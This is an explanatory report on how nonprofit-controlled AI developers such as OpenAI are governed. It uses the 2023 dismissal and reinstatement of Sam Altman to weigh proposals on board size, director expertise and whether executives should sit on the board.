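# Board size, director experience and executives on the board at nonprofit-controlled AI developers

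## What is a nonprofit-controlled AI developer, and what can its board do?

A nonprofit-controlled AI developer is a for-profit company that builds AI systems under a nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the main example. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit has control so that a small group of directors can put that mission first when it conflicts with profit. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Critics have argued since then about how many people such a board needs, what experience they should have, and whether the company's executives should sit on it.

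### Why put a company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to private owners, so it has no shares to sell to investors and depends largely on gifts. According to Fortune (2019), this structure suited AI research badly. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Many of its competitors belonged to companies with large cloud-computing businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. When it announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers.

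An ordinary company can raise that kind of money, but its directors then owe their first loyalty to its investors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that where safety and profit conflict, the law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, favours shareholders' returns, though courts give directors considerable discretion in practice. The hybrid is an attempt to raise the money without putting investors' returns first. Investors buy into the company and share in its profits, but they do not choose the people who control it.

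### OpenAI's structures of 2019 and 2025

The for-profit arm of 2019 was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money but don't run it. The limited partners were investors and employees. The nonprofit wholly owned the company that served as general partner, so the nonprofit's board governed the business directly. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, found that the nonprofit also used this general partner to manage another company beneath the partnership, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The lower company's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

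OpenAI also capped investors' returns. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019, the board had three employees, including Altman, and five outside members.

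In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the idea after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. The restructuring also removed the caps on profit, and all investors now own ordinary stock. At closing the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other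 investors held the rest.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit has less control than it had before. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, used to manage the business. It now chooses the directors who manage it, and can veto safety decisions and a short list of other matters. The Foundation can remove directors, but shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders seem unlikely to do this without the Foundation's support for now, because if votes follow shares, they would need about nine tenths of the shares it does not hold. It would become easier if new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake.

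The overlap between the two boards seems a more serious weakness. At closing, every Foundation director except one also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's reason was to avoid "fragmented governance", which is a reasonable concern because two boards at odds could paralyse a company. But the power to appoint and remove directors is a check only when the people who hold it are willing to use it, and directors are unlikely to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain also concludes that the nonprofit's control is nominal if the overlapping directors come to be loyal mainly to the company.

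Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is often discussed alongside OpenAI but has no nonprofit parent. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC) partly controlled by a trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic is a useful comparison for OpenAI because it faces the same commercial pressures but has a different way of choosing its board.

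### What the board can do

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's board either manages its business and affairs or directs the people who do. At all but small companies, executives run the business from day to day, and directors influence it through four powers: they appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve major decisions, obtain information, and (in a nonprofit like OpenAI's) choose their own successors.

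Since 2025 these powers have been split between OpenAI's two boards. The company's board now oversees the chief executive. The Foundation's board can dismiss him only indirectly, by replacing company directors until a majority is willing to do it. Under the 2019 structure, the Foundation's board could dismiss him directly, and it did so.

The nonprofit's power to approve major decisions is partly a power to veto them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which that office did not oppose the restructuring, requires the company to get the nonprofit's written consent before it changes its stated mission, sells itself or its material assets, or, with narrow exceptions, gives other shares a vote on directors. A committee of the nonprofit's board, the Safety and Security Committee, can also halt the release of a model. The chief executive or someone he designates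 ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker notes, so the committee has to know enough, early enough, to step in.

The board's other powers therefore depend on its power to get information, which relies most on the goodwill of the executives it supervises. Directors have a right to ask for information, but executives prepare most of what directors see. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it.

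A nonprofit differs most from a normal company in how it chooses new directors. Most nonprofit boards, including OpenAI's, are self-perpetuating, meaning that the sitting members choose the new ones. Delaware requires only one director and sets no limit on how long a director may serve, according to a summary by Independent Sector (2016), an association of US nonprofits. Delaware law would therefore allow the body that controls OpenAI Group, a company worth about $500 billion at the closing valuation, to consist of one person who never leaves. OpenAI's own rules and its agreements with the two states prevent this.

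### What directors owe, and to whom

The law imposes fiduciary duties on directors because they look after something that is not theirs. According to a LegalTech News article on the 2023 dismissal, the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Also according to the article, Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors by standards they developed for business companies, a rule that goes back to *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofit corporations.

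Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the corporation and, through it, to the stockholders as a whole. Aprill and colleagues write that nonprofit directors instead owe theirs to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. In the California memorandum, the duties are owed to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

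The LegalTech News article, written soon after the dismissal, doubted that the law allowed OpenAI's directors to serve humanity to the exclusion of the business's investors and employees. Aprill and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, arguing that if the directors feared they could no longer tell whether Altman was advancing the charitable purpose, it was their job to act on that fear. The documents support Aprill and colleagues. Every investor and employee had signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the memorandum of 2025 restates where the nonprofit directors' duties lie. Some doubt remains because the memorandum is an agreement with a regulator, not a court ruling.

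The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2018) requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. The section does not specify how much weight directors should give each. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

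The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. Under the rule established in *Revlon*, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the highest price reasonably available. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* that this rule does not bind PBC directors, because a mandate to maximise price contradicts their duty to balance competing interests. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains the reasoning. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's board could have refused the same offer. The ruling is the first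 on the question, and the law firm Weil describes Delaware decisions on PBC directors' duties as scarce.

The law permits directors to put the public first but doesn't require it. Under the same section of the code, directors owe no duty to anyone on the basis of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, they must hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Stockholders are the people least likely to object when a company favors profit over the public benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use its public purpose as a pretext and that little in the PBC form would stop it.

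OpenAI's charter is stricter on questions of safety and security, where the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard stockholders' returns. Not For Private Gain supports this rule but faults it for not explicitly covering other areas where the same conflict arises, such as lobbying. A director who sits on both boards therefore owes the mission undivided loyalty at the Foundation's meetings. At the company's meetings, the same director must balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and of the people affected, except on safety and security. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on the difference, but training alone seems unlikely to keep the roles separate.

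### Why accountability is harder here

For a board, accountability means that some person or body can learn of a decision, demand reasons for it, and reverse it or replace those who made it. The chief executive is accountable to the board, but it is much less clear who the board is accountable to.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can take them to court. These checks are imperfect, but a nonprofit has neither. Nobody outside the boardroom votes on its directors. Aprill and colleagues explain that Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf, and that the members are commonly the directors themselves, who would have to sue themselves. Ousted directors might find a way to sue, and a court might in rare circumstances authorise somebody else. The federal tax authority checks that a charity's assets serve a valid charitable purpose, but generally does not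 require it to be the purpose in the founding documents.

That leaves the state attorney general, who in Delaware legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, but only Delaware handles questions about who sits on the board. In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues expected little from either office, calling Delaware "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and citing regulators' depleted budgets.

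The restructuring of 2025 shows that they were somewhat too pessimistic, since the two attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon its original plan and accept binding terms. But the case was favourable for a regulator, because it involved a single, publicly known transaction, and Delaware spent a year reviewing it with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. A decision to release a model, or to keep a chief executive whom some directors distrust, may give an attorney general no such opportunity to intervene. Not For Private Gain judges that the offices' formal reach has narrowed, because the nonprofit they regulate now controls less of the business. It adds that their oversight may be more active in practice, because they have specific terms to enforce and meet regularly with OpenAI.

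Outsiders also find it hard to learn what the board has decided. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. A Delaware PBC has to report on its public purpose only to its stockholders, and only every two years, though OpenAI has promised California a public report at least annually. Even with good disclosure, it would be hard to measure whether AI is benefiting humanity, because there is no agreed figure for that comparable to profit.

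Much of this is deliberate, because the hybrid exists to free directors from shareholders who want returns. As a result, McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe, "no one controls the board but the board itself". This insulation protects a negligent board as well as a conscientious one. Any change to such a board should therefore make someone better able to find out what has been decided, demand reasons, undo the decision or replace the people responsible. More directors, or more experienced ones, might well help a board hold its chief executive to account in these ways, but they would not by themselves give anyone outside the board the means to hold it to account.

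## What did the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive show about its board?

Within five days of dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him gave up their seats. The episode is the best available test of a nonprofit board that controls an AI developer, because the directors used their strongest power. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its turn towards profit, and in 2025 and 2026 lawyers in the case took sworn testimony about the dismissal from most of the people involved.

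### Who sat on the board

OpenAI's nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. By late summer three had left and had not been replaced: Reid Hoffman, an investor; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Three of the remaining six worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

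OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the dismissal described most of the board as independent. Most of the four directors who stayed on were, but until that day half the board had worked for the company. Altman seems to have counted himself among the independent directors. Toner complained in 2024 that he had claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

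A Delaware board acts by simple majority unless its rules require more, so four of the six votes were enough. Altman and Brockman were losing their positions, so the other four directors all had to agree. The three outside directors could only have tied the vote on their own, so they needed a company executive to join them, and Sutskever did. In January, when the board had nine members, the same four would have needed a fifth vote.

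In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the rapid departures of directors in 2023 produced one. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever told the jury much the same.

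It is less clear why the three seats stayed empty. There is little evidence for the usual explanation, which is that the directors could not agree on replacements because new members would have decided which side controlled the board. Willison (2023) reproduces a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who inferred that Altman wanted Toner off the board because he would then have had a temporary majority and could have filled the vacancies with allies. Without Toner, three of the five directors would have been executives, but the inference holds only if Sutskever would have voted with the other two. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, but by then he had been thinking about removing Altman for many months.

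### How the directors built their case

The attempt to remove Toner followed an article she published in October 2023. Sutskever recalled it as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to have written. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner alleges that after it appeared, Altman lied to other directors to push her out, which matches earlier reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

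In the same month, two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman, Toner said in an interview covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). According to Fortune (2026), Toner later testified that the starting point was when Sutskever approached her and confided his concerns. The outside directors then asked Sutskever for supporting material, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo.

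Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He also wrote a second memo, which criticised Brockman.

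### From dismissal to reinstatement

The four directors voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November and announced the decision the next day. Their statement gave only one reason, his lack of candour with the board, and included no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was removed as chair but was supposed to stay at the company and report to her. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

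According to Sutskever, by Saturday the directors were considering a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know which company had approached the other, and he said that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive. If he is right, the directors began looking for people to run OpenAI only after they had dismissed Altman.

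Murati was unwilling to do it for long. She testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. She also texted Altman "Sam this is very bad" when he asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction.

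On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. He did not have the directors' evidence either. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that he threatened to resign unless the board provided proof of Altman's wrongdoing.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs in a new research group. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated summary of reporting on the trial, puts the number of signatures at over 750, which would have been nearly the whole staff. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

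Executives told the directors in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was present, remembered her saying so even more directly. Fortune (2023) reports that she said she was responding to an "intimidation tactic" aimed at getting her to restore Altman. Older companies with charitable owners also face the question of whether a board serves a mission by letting the company fail.

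The two sides reached an agreement on 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. OpenAI put Taylor and Summers in charge of a review of what had happened (OpenAI, 2023), and on 8 December they hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

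### What is established and what people still dispute

WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had hurried, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had acted within their discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

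Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024), so the findings were not entirely in Altman's favor. But the two directors who supervised the review had gained their seats through the settlement that brought him back, and they used its findings to endorse that settlement. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. In an article described by The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI never explained how it concluded that the dismissal was unnecessary and did not share the report inside or outside the company. Without the full report, it is hard to say how much weight its conclusion about Altman's conduct deserves.

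The accounts agree that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. The board's statement gave this reason, and WilmerHale accepted it. Within weeks of the dismissal, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust and not AI safety, according to another report in The Decoder. The accounts also agree that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning its board. Toner said that the directors learned of it on Twitter, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that it "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with directors. She works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but her testimony fits what Toner had said two years earlier.

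It is much less clear how dishonest Altman had been. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one former director who voted against him described a "toxic culture of lying" in recorded testimony. Murati said he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite.

The most specific allegation concerns an internal body that reviewed models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him. Sutskever's memo describes what appears to be the same episode, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he had heard about it from Murati. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

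Other parts of the memo were weaker still. It repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, disputes a later account of how Altman left, according to *OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi. The post also quotes a New Yorker investigation's account of a call shortly after the dismissal, in which directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality," though Altman does not recall saying it.

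The trial did not resolve this. The judge remarked that it came down to whom the jurors believed (Mint, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*), and the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable goals, so the jurors could reject them whatever they thought of the directors' decision.

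### Was the board too small, or too inexperienced?

People have offered three main explanations of the board's failure: it was too small and inexperienced, executives controlled what it knew, and it could not withstand pressure from employees and investors. These explanations are compatible. Executives' control of information seems to best explain why the directors dismissed the chief executive, inexperience how they handled the dismissal, and dependence on employees and investors why they reversed it.

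The evidence that the board was inexperienced is strong. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters", a judgement that presumably includes himself. His memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but he spoke to none of them because it did not occur to him, and he could not recall discussing the idea with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors also chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman to stay, and they misjudged the staff, whom Sutskever had not expected to feel strongly either way.

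More experienced directors would probably have handled most of this differently. They would have hired outside lawyers to investigate, put the allegations to Altman, made sure his successor supported the decision, and prepared an explanation for staff and investors. These are ordinary precautions when a board dismisses a chief executive, and none of them requires knowledge of AI. General business experience might not have been enough, though, because D'Angelo had run a technology company for years and voted with the others.

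The board also had a reason to act quickly. WilmerHale's review took three months, and even a three-week inquiry would have been hard to hide from Altman, who sat on the board. Sutskever thought that Altman would use any warning to end the matter. The board could have suspended him while lawyers investigated, but that might have provoked the same revolt. An experienced board might also have decided not to dismiss him at all. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not mandate removal, so a formal warning and stricter reporting rules would have been a defensible response. Toner would presumably answer that stricter reporting is of little use when the directors don't believe the reports.

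The evidence on size points the other way, because the board could dismiss Altman only after it had shrunk. With nine members, the four would have had to persuade Hoffman, Hurd or Zilis. Zilis might have been open to it, since she testified that she had raised concerns about Altman internally a couple of times. But Sutskever, who had watched the larger board for years, did not think there were enough votes. A doubtful fifth director might well have asked whether anyone had spoken to the people named in the memo, which could have prevented the board's worst mistake. A larger group would also have been more likely to leak. A board of nine would probably not have dismissed Altman that November, which counts in favour of larger boards only if the dismissal was wrong.

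### Did executives control what the board knew?

In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, Toner said that the directors did not get the information they needed to do their job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. In 2024 she had presented the release of ChatGPT as an example of Altman withholding information, but she described it to SRF as a sign of how fast AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. The later account is less critical of Altman but perhaps more worrying for other boards, because it means that directors can be left uninformed even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

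Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. Her statement and that finding can both be true if the directors had no particular fear about a product but had stopped believing what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its products. For a board with a safety mission, that distrust is arguably more serious than fear about a particular product, because it affects every later decision.

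The clearest sign of the directors' weak position is that they finally learned more because two executives decided to tell them. Murati supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever, who by his own account fully believed her, arranged them into a case. The directors had been relying on Altman's version of events and now relied on Murati's, with Sutskever as the intermediary. By her own testimony, Murati had supplied much of the evidence for a dismissal she did not want, and during the crisis she wanted Altman back. The directors had little evidence they could publish without her help, which may be one reason they gave so little to Shear and the employees.

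The three executive directors used their positions differently. Altman, if Toner is right, used private conversations with fellow directors to try to remove a critic. Sutskever brought the outside directors information they could not get otherwise, then supplied the deciding vote. The testimony contains little about how Brockman acted as chair before the dismissal, except that the directors who dismissed Altman kept their discussions from him. Sutskever's presence on the board thus made the dismissal possible, and the presence of Altman and Brockman was a reason to conduct it in secret. This episode is relevant to whether executives should have board seats, but it is only one case and cannot settle the question.

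More directors would not have solved the problem. The board still had nine members when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it got no more notice than a board of six would have. More experienced directors might have helped more. After that release, they would probably have insisted on advance notice of major products and on regular meetings with other senior staff without Altman. A year of such meetings might have let the directors hear Murati's complaints directly from her, early enough to ask Altman about them. But an executive who is afraid of the chief executive may say nothing even in a scheduled meeting, and Sutskever took about a year to speak even though he sat on the board.

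### Could the board withstand employees and investors?

The directors kept their legal power throughout. No court or regulator ordered them to reinstate Altman, and the investors could not vote to remove them. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members, so the three outsiders could still have outvoted Sutskever when he changed his mind. They agreed to reinstate Altman because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

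The agreement that employees had signed, which put the mission ahead of their stakes, did not oblige anyone to keep working at OpenAI. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to everyone who left and had the money and computers to put them to work, which made the threat in the employees' letter credible. Employees would have lost a great deal by resigning together before the offer, but after it the nonprofit stood to lose much more than they did.

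This is the best explanation of the reversal, but the board was partly responsible for the staff's reaction because it had not explained the dismissal to them. Fortune (2023) describes the first interim chief executive moving to rehire Altman, and the second was ready to leave if the board produced no evidence. If the directors had been able to publish the findings of a proper inquiry, some staff might have accepted the decision, and far fewer might have signed the letter. Such findings might also have changed very little. Employees who owned part of the company had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman, and many would have seen Microsoft's offer as the safer choice whatever the evidence.

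A larger board would have received the same letter and faced the same choice, but experienced directors would have been more likely to anticipate it. They could have sounded out Microsoft beforehand, though Microsoft might have warned Altman, or found a successor whom the researchers respected. Such preparation might have kept Altman out, or at least won the departing directors better terms. The terms they did win lasted less than four months. In March 2024, the new board endorsed Altman's rehiring and returned him to the board.

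## Which changes to the board have been proposed, and what is each meant to repair?

Most of the proposals date from the weeks after Altman's dismissal. Some were meant to fix the board of six directors that held office until 17 November 2023, and others the board of three men that took over, Adam D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The first board knew a good deal about AI but little about governing a large company, and the second had roughly the opposite problem.

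### More directors

Patricia Lenkov, founder of the recruitment firm Agility Executive Search, thought three directors were too few. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, MacLellan (2023) reports her view that a board needs many voices to supply counterarguments and reduce the risk of groupthink. Lenkov's firm makes its money by recruiting senior people, so she has some interest in the answer. A week earlier, the venture capitalist Laurie Yoler had made a similar point about the board of six, saying that companies always do better with a larger board that has a mix of experience (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). Yoler has sat on more than 25 boards in Silicon Valley, but "always" is a strong claim to rest on one person's experience.

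Altman also thought the board's shrinkage had done harm. In a March 2024 interview, he said of the three vacancies that "we couldn't agree on who to add" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). This is direct evidence that disagreement kept the seats empty, though he did not say whether the directors were fighting over control. He endorsed Taylor's idea of recruiting directors in slates, several at once, so that their skills complement one another. Slates might also have helped the divided board of 2023, because each side could have accepted the other's candidate in return for its own.

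None of them named a number. The closest thing to a rule is in *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). An AI ethics board reviews or advises on a company's conduct, but it is not a board of directors and usually cannot force the directors to do anything. The paper found that most such boards have between 10 and 20 members, and it recommends adding members as the workload grows. Larger boards can examine more cases in more detail, while smaller ones reach agreement more easily but are more affected by one member's conflict of interest. A conflict also has more effect on a small board of directors. On OpenAI's board of six, each conflicted director held a sixth of the votes.

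The same paper describes a case where size made no difference. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. OpenAI's nine directors were in a similar position when the company released ChatGPT.

*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by governance specialists at the business school, doubts that any enlargement of the board could be enough. It argues that no six people could be competent to decide how fast and how safely AI should develop for the benefit of humanity, and proposes moving such questions to industry bodies and governments. This seems right about the largest questions, but a board still has to decide whether to release a particular model or keep a particular chief executive, and the article doesn't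 show that a better board would make these decisions badly.

### Different experience

The critics disagreed more about which experience was missing. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, wrote *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023) while Altman was still out of his job. It described the directors' skills as "focused almost entirely on emerging technology risk". The firm thought that directors who understood the danger to society of moving too fast did not necessarily understand the danger to OpenAI of alienating its employees and investors, but it conceded that the board might have been doing its duty by protecting the mission. INSEAD Knowledge similarly wanted more "corporate heavyweights" who could manage the relationship with Microsoft. Yoler thought that much of what a board needs is general knowledge, such as how to handle employees, large partners and conflicts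 of interest.

These criticisms fit the events well, since the directors badly misjudged the staff. But once Taylor and Summers joined, the critics began asking for the opposite. Greg Lau, who leads the board advisory practice at RSR Partners, told MacLellan that the two would bring "a sense of order" but that the board needed people who understood AI and the debate about its future. Lenkov wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience, and directors from other parts of the world. MacLellan added that the board, already all white, was now also all male.

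Others wanted an even wider range of expertise and backgrounds. In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, an opinion article for The Information, the entrepreneur Tom Chavez proposed an interdisciplinary computer scientist and specialists in data ethics, neuroscience, political strategy and the philosophy of mind. According to an extract published by his firm Superset, he wanted them because AI poses moral and political problems as well as engineering ones. He is right about that, but he was choosing people to think about AI, and a board also has to supervise a chief executive. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a specialist in AI governance, told VentureBeat that the board should include people from outside the United States and be open about how it chose new members.

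OpenAI's own plan drew on several of these ideas. In November 2023, according to OpenAI, Taylor promised directors with experience "from technology to safety to policy". OpenAI (2024) announced the first three in March 2024. They came from a charitable foundation, a corporate legal department and a grocery-delivery company, and none was an AI researcher. Altman said soon afterwards that the board was looking for people who knew nonprofits, law and governance, or how to run companies. He thought some directors, but not all, needed to be technical experts.

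A board with expertise in AI safety was proposed before the crisis. In April and May 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. One respondent suggested an independent board with technical safety expertise and a mandate to put society's benefit above profit. This was in reply to a question about what the survey had left out, so nobody rated the suggestion and its support among the experts is unknown. The respondents did rate some related measures, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A board committee on risk averaged 1.4, and background checks on directors and outside audits of governance each averaged 1.3. The experts agreed with nearly all 50 measures in the survey, and these scores are close to the overall average of 1.39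 and well below the 1.9 for assessing a model's risks before release.

The most detailed later proposal comes from two law professors, Fan and Nguyen (2025), who argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that state law should require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would review the company's compliance with its safety rules, commission regular audits and take advice from experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on a listed company's audit committee, which includes someone who understands accounts. Such expertise would help directors question what executives tell them, but it wouldn't guarantee that they are told everything. Schuett and colleagues argue that, for this reason, part-time directors also need an independent ally inside the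 company.

### Executives on or off the board

Hardly anyone seems to have argued for more executives on OpenAI's board. The closest thing to a defence of even one seat is Altman's remark in Axios' *Altman*, an interview shortly after his return, that he could imagine not being on the board, "even though I think CEOs usually are". He was appealing to custom, and did not say what a nonprofit's board would gain from following it. A better argument would be that executives know things outside directors do not, as Sutskever's role in the dismissal showed.

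The case against having executives on the board is more developed. INSEAD Knowledge warns of conflicts of interest when one person holds more than one of the roles of founder, director and executive. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held all three at OpenAI. The article also says that divided founders can be nearly fatal to a board because the other directors have to take sides, and it recommends that outside directors make the founders settle their differences or leave the board. It notes that Altman kept much informal power after losing his seat, so removing an executive from the board would not by itself make the board independent of him.

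Executives can also keep their board seats but leave particular decisions to outsiders. In May 2024 OpenAI put Altman on the board's new Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to evaluate the company's safeguards, so he was helping to judge processes for which he was responsible. Fortune (2024) noted that his appointment might attract scrutiny because Jan Leike, a departing leader of OpenAI's safety research, had just accused the company of neglecting safety. Fan and Nguyen propose a committee that would exclude him, though he could still vote on its recommendations as a member of the full board.

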